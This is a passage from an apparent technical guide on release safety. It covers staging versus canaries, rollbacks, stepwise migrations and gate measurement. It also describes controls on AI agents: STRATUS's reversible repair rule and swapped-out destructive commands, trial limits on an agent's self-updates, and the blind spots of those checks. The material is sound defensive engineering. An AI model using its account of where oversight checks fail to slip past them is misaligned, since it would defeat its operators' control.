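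The case for testing mainly in production is strongest for busy services whose changes are easy to reverse. A canary on a service like the shop's product search provides about as much evidence in an hour as staging does in a week, and that evidence comes from real requests. The money saved on a second environment can pay for better monitoring and faster rollback. Staging can also create false confidence, since another night there would not have shortened any of the long outages described earlier.

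The case for staging first is that a change can do widespread harm even when it receives a small share of traffic. One of the order service's thirty copies can run a query that locks a table for all of them, or delete records that belong to everyone. Customers also use some operations too rarely for a canary to test. If they request ten refunds a day, a canary on one copy will handle about one every three days. And if no person has read an agent's change, a canary makes customers the first people to try it.

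At Graphite, the engineer chose staging, which he built around the end of 2022 in a separate cloud account. The company's employees moved their daily work there. Each version runs in staging for an hour before automatic promotion. A few days after he added the wait, a bug stopped pull requests from loading, and a colleague noticed within 60 seconds. They paused promotion and fixed the bug without any customer seeing it. This worked because Graphite's employees use the product all day. A company that makes payroll software or controls warehouses can't easily fill staging with its own staff.

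The choice therefore depends on the change:

| Change | Where to spend most of the waiting time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search results, page layout, caching | Production | Heavy traffic, cheap failures, quick reversal |
| Connection limits, worker pools | Staging under load, then production through a daily peak | The danger depends on the total across all copies |
| Refunds, monthly invoices | Staging | Few real requests |
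| Payments, access rights | Staging, then a canary with few users | A single failure can be expensive |
| Deletions, data migrations | Staging with a restored copy of production data | A canary doesn't reduce the loss for those it reaches |

For most ordinary code, it is better to wait about an hour in staging and longer in production than the reverse. An AI-proposed change that nobody has reviewed should have the longer staging period.

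### Deletions, migrations and dangerous equipment

A canary for a deletion might remove 1% of the records first. If the script selects the wrong records, the affected customers still lose their data. The team can instead run the script on a production backup restored to an isolated account and have a person inspect a sample of what it would delete. In production, the first step should only hide the records.

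Data migrations, which convert stored data from one form to another, also benefit from a rehearsal on a restored backup, because old and irregular records are the most likely to break the conversion. The rehearsal also shows how long the migration takes and which tables it locks. Engineers at Graphite at first disliked running each migration twice, in staging and in production, and risking that someone would forget one of the runs. They came to value the rehearsal after a few frightening database operations.

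Safety-critical equipment is harder still. Suppose an agent proposes new software for a hospital drug pump, and the hospital will accept no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours. By the 3/n rule, excluding a higher rate with 95% confidence takes three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years for one pump. A canary release would test the software on patients. The manufacturer can run the new version in *shadow mode*, where the old version controls the pump and engineers compare the doses that the two versions calculate, but these runs will rarely include the emergencies that matter most. Most of the assurance has to come from analysing the design, from tests on simulated patients, and from a separate dose limit that the new software can't change.

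### What a rollback restores

A rollback restores the earlier version's code and settings but does not undo what the newer version did while running. The shop takes about 1,670 orders in two hours. If the new version handled them badly, a rollback stops further damage, but customers have already received the emails, the payment company has charged their cards, and some parcels may have left. A rollback also doesn't restore deleted data. If the new version stored orders in a format that the old one can't read, rolling back can cause a second failure.

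Even ordinary incidents can need more than a rollback. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how engineers respond to incidents, describes a release that wrote so many log entries that disks filled up and the system failed. Engineers had to roll back the release and clear the logs. In another incident, someone accidentally deployed an old configuration, and engineers had to clear caches as well as restore the right configuration. Each incident took hours to fix. Rollback also becomes less useful as a version ages, which is one reason Microsoft could not quickly remove a defect that was several months old.

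*Evidence-Governed Adoption* recommends preparing a recovery package that includes the earlier configuration, the tool versions it works with, the feature flag settings and any steps needed to convert data back. AWS advises teams to trigger a rollback before they need one. The shop should do this in staging after the new version has taken some orders, because a rollback on an empty database can't reveal a data format problem.

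Turning off a feature flag is often faster than rolling back the whole version, since the rest of the version keeps running. Like a rollback, it cannot recall an email that has already been sent.

### Splitting an irreversible change into steps

A team can often postpone the irreversible part of a change until it has plenty of evidence. Suppose the shop stores each delivery address as one block of text, and an agent proposes storing the street, town and postcode separately. Converting every record and deleting the old text in one release would leave the previous version with nothing to read. The shop can do it in six steps instead:

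| Step | How to undo it |
|---|---|
| 1. Add three empty fields | Remove them |
| 2. Save new addresses in both forms, but keep reading the old one | Return to the previous version |
| 3. Convert existing addresses in batches and compare the two forms | Empty the new fields |
| 4. Read the new fields, but keep saving both forms | Read the old text again |
| 5. Stop saving the old text | Rebuild the missing text from the new fields, then return to step 4 |
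| 6. Archive the old text and delete it from the database | Restore it from the archive, for as long as the archive exists |

Undoing the change gets harder at step 5, when new orders stop including the old text, so the team should test the rebuilding program before that step. An agent can write all six steps in an afternoon, but the pipeline has to release them one at a time, each with its own healthy period. Amazon's sample review checklist supports this order, since it has reviewers check whether everything a change depends on is already in production and whether the team can roll the change back without problems.

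A delay can serve the same purpose for messages and payments. During a canary, the shop can hold confirmation emails for 15 minutes and discard them if the canary fails. It can reserve money on a customer's card at checkout and collect it only when the parcel ships. Once an action has taken effect outside the shop, the team can only compensate for it, for example with a refund.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption* applies the same caution to an agent's updates to itself. Under its two-phase commitment, an update that passes its audit becomes permanent only after a limited trial and a second decision. The team can limit the trial by share of requests, group of users, available tools, number of actions or running time. Limiting the share of requests may be enough for an agent that only summarises documents, but the paper suggests shadow mode or approval of each action for one that edits records or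 starts outside processes. The agent must not modify itself during the trial, because otherwise the team would be observing a version that never passed the audit.

The shop can apply the same rule to its address change by leaving step 6 until after the second decision. The evidence for the method is limited, though, because the paper's only experiment simulates the statistical audit, and nobody has tested the trial stage on a working agent.

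### Safe before and after, but unsafe in between

A change can leave a system in the right state and still cause an outage on the way there. Bilal and colleagues describe this in computer networks, where devices adopt new settings at different times. Halfway through an update, one router may send traffic to a second that sends it straight back. The traffic circulates until the second router updates, and the final configuration is entirely correct. They require every state during the update to satisfy the safety rules:

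I(x_t) = 1 for every time t from 0 to T

Here x_t is the state of the network at time t, I equals 1 when that state satisfies all the rules, and T is the time when the update ends.

A health gate can easily miss such a fault. The shop's timer starts only after every copy of the new version has started, so eight healthy hours don't show whether the changeover went well. The team should send test orders to staging throughout each deployment and judge those results separately. It should also pause a deployment halfway for a while, because a failed release can leave production in that state.

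Sometimes putting the changes in a better order is enough. If the shop moves its database to a new address, it should open the firewall to the new address before closing the old one. *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (2026) presents software that searches for a safe order of network updates. According to its discussion, sometimes no safe order exists unless engineers add temporary changes, such as removing a fixed route and restoring it later. The software checks the network after each update has settled, so engineers need other tools to check it while an update is still taking effect.

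### STRATUS and the no-regression rule

Agents that repair live systems often can't wait for staging. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs cloud services without human help. One agent detects a failure, a second diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and a fourth undoes the repair if it makes things worse. Ordinary program code determines which agent runs next, and only one agent at a time may change the live system.

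STRATUS calculates the severity of a failure as a weighted sum:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service promises + w₃ × unhealthy machines

A total outage counts as infinite severity. Before a repair, STRATUS records the starting state. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity is the same or lower, it keeps the repair, and otherwise it restores the recorded state. Chen and colleagues call this rule *transactional no-regression*. Every action must be reversible, so STRATUS refuses destructive commands or replaces them. For example, when an agent asks to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup disk instead.

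Using GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in one benchmark and 9 of 18 in another. The next-best agent solved 6 of the 13, and the reference agent for the second benchmark had a success rate of 9.2%. The ability to undo changes mattered a great deal. On the 13 problems, STRATUS solved 2 when it had only one attempt and 3 when it could retry without first undoing the failed attempt, so that each new attempt started from whatever damage the last one had left.

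Chen and colleagues also report a weakness in the second benchmark. STRATUS solved eight of its problems by restarting failed components, which worked because the artificial faults did not return after a restart, whereas a wrong setting in a real system would. They acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult where an action affects an application's own data or outside systems. A current model might succeed more often than the older ones tested, but it would have the same limits on undoing changes.

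The rule also compares severity only at the start and end of a repair. In one of the paper's examples, severity rises from 12 to 18 while the agent empties a machine, then falls to 9, and STRATUS keeps the repair. Customers might notice the temporary rise, even though other agents never see it. The severity score doesn't account for wrong prices, and a check immediately after a repair will miss a slow leak. A healthy period after each repair would help with the leak, as long as the system can still restore the earlier state when that period ends.

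*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) limits agents to proposing seven kinds of recovery action, and a separate program checks each proposal before running it. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, the evidence for such safeguards comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### Measuring the gate

A team needs three measurements to judge whether its gate is worth the wait:

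- **Share of faults caught:** faulty changes the gate blocked, divided by all faulty changes that reached it.
- **Share of good changes blocked:** good changes the gate blocked, divided by all good changes that reached it.
- **Time to detect escaped faults:** the time from release to production until somebody finds the fault.

Suppose 1,000 changes reach the shop's gate in three months. The gate blocks 60, which engineers investigate, finding that 42 were faulty and 18 were good. Of the 940 it passes, eight have turned out to be faulty so far. The gate has apparently caught 42 of 50 faulty changes (84%) and blocked 18 of 950 good ones (1.9%). The 1.9% is fairly reliable, because a few undiscovered faults among 950 changes would hardly alter it. The 84% is too high if any of the promoted changes contain faults that nobody has found.

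The team can measure the gate without waiting for those faults to appear by planting some, extending the earlier test from one deliberately broken version to 20 different ones. The release system must refuse to send these versions to production even if the gate passes them. If the gate catches 14, its estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 88%. The interval has these limits because a gate with a true rate of 46% would catch 14 or more only about one time in forty, and a gate with a true rate of 88% would catch 14 or fewer about as rarely. If the gate catches 70 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 60% to 79%. Twenty planted faults are enough to show that a gate is very poor, but not that a new version is slightly better than the old one.

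The result also depends on which faults the team plants. Suppose the 20 consist of five of each kind:

| Planted fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| Crashes and errors | 5 of 5 |
| Slow leaks | 4 of 5 |
| Wrong totals | 4 of 5 |
| Failures under heavy load | 1 of 5 |

If 60% of real faults appear only under heavy load, 20% are wrong totals and the other two kinds make up 10% each, the gate would catch about 46% of them, assuming these rates are right. The team should plant faults in the same proportions as its past incidents and report the results for each kind separately.

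*Evidence-Governed Adoption* simulates an acceptance rule that uses a separate sample to measure how much the evaluator exaggerates an update's benefits, then corrects for that. With a representative sample, the rule accepted no harmful updates in 3,000 simulated campaigns, but when the sample showed only a fifth of the real exaggeration, the rule accepted at least one harmful update in every campaign.

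### Why the count of escaped faults is too low

The shop's count of eight escaped faults includes only those somebody has noticed. It leaves out latent faults, and Microsoft's would have been missing from such a count for more than three months. The count can also miss faults that are already doing harm, such as making a service return wrong answers. *How Bad Can a Bug Get?* (2019) describes earlier research which found that cloud systems tend to keep running when a bug has corrupted data, so users don't perceive an outage.

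The planted faults give a rough estimate of how many escaped faults are still undiscovered. If the gate catches 70% of faults, the 42 it caught imply about 60 in total. Eighteen then escaped, and since eight of those are known, ten are still undiscovered. At the lower end of the interval, 46%, about 41 are undiscovered, and at the upper end none are. The estimate is still useful because it discourages the team from assuming that the eight known escapes are the only ones.

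Recent changes also look better than old ones because their faults have had less time to appear. To compare two quarters fairly, the team should count only faults found within, say, 90 days of each release. Time to detect has a similar bias, since the average covers only faults that somebody has found. A sudden rise in that average can be good news if engineers have started finding old faults.

### Graphite's result and studies of incidents

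Graphite reports that its rate of production regressions fell by three-quarters after it introduced the one-hour wait. This figure comes from a single company, which has not published the counts behind it or the length of time it compared. Graphite's engineers paused promotion once or twice a week because of faults they had found in staging.

The way Graphite introduced staging could also have changed the count. Its employees had been using production and reporting what broke, so after they moved to staging, some production faults may have gone unreported. A fall of three-quarters is still plausible for a product whose makers use it all day, especially for obvious faults like a page that won't load. But it is weak evidence about an unattended gate that depends on test requests and alarms.

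*Failures and Fixes*, a retrospective study of production incidents, concludes that nearly all the incidents it analysed were at least partly failures of testing, combined with systems that could not tolerate the fault. A longer healthy period might still have missed many of them. Once engineers know the cause of an incident, they can usually describe a test that would have found it, but without that knowledge they might have had to run thousands of other tests as well.

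Much other incident research covers different topics. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reviews earlier work at Microsoft on monitoring gaps, how engineers sort incidents, and how long they take to limit the damage. These studies can help a team shorten an outage, but they don't measure what a staging gate would have stopped.

A team can get a more useful answer from its own escaped faults. For each one, someone who didn't write the change records the cheapest measure that would have exposed it, such as more hours, more requests, a different input, heavier load or a production canary, and estimates the cost of applying it to every similar change. If only one of the shop's eight escaped faults needed more hours and four needed unusual orders, the shop should spend its money on better test orders and leave the timer at eight hours.
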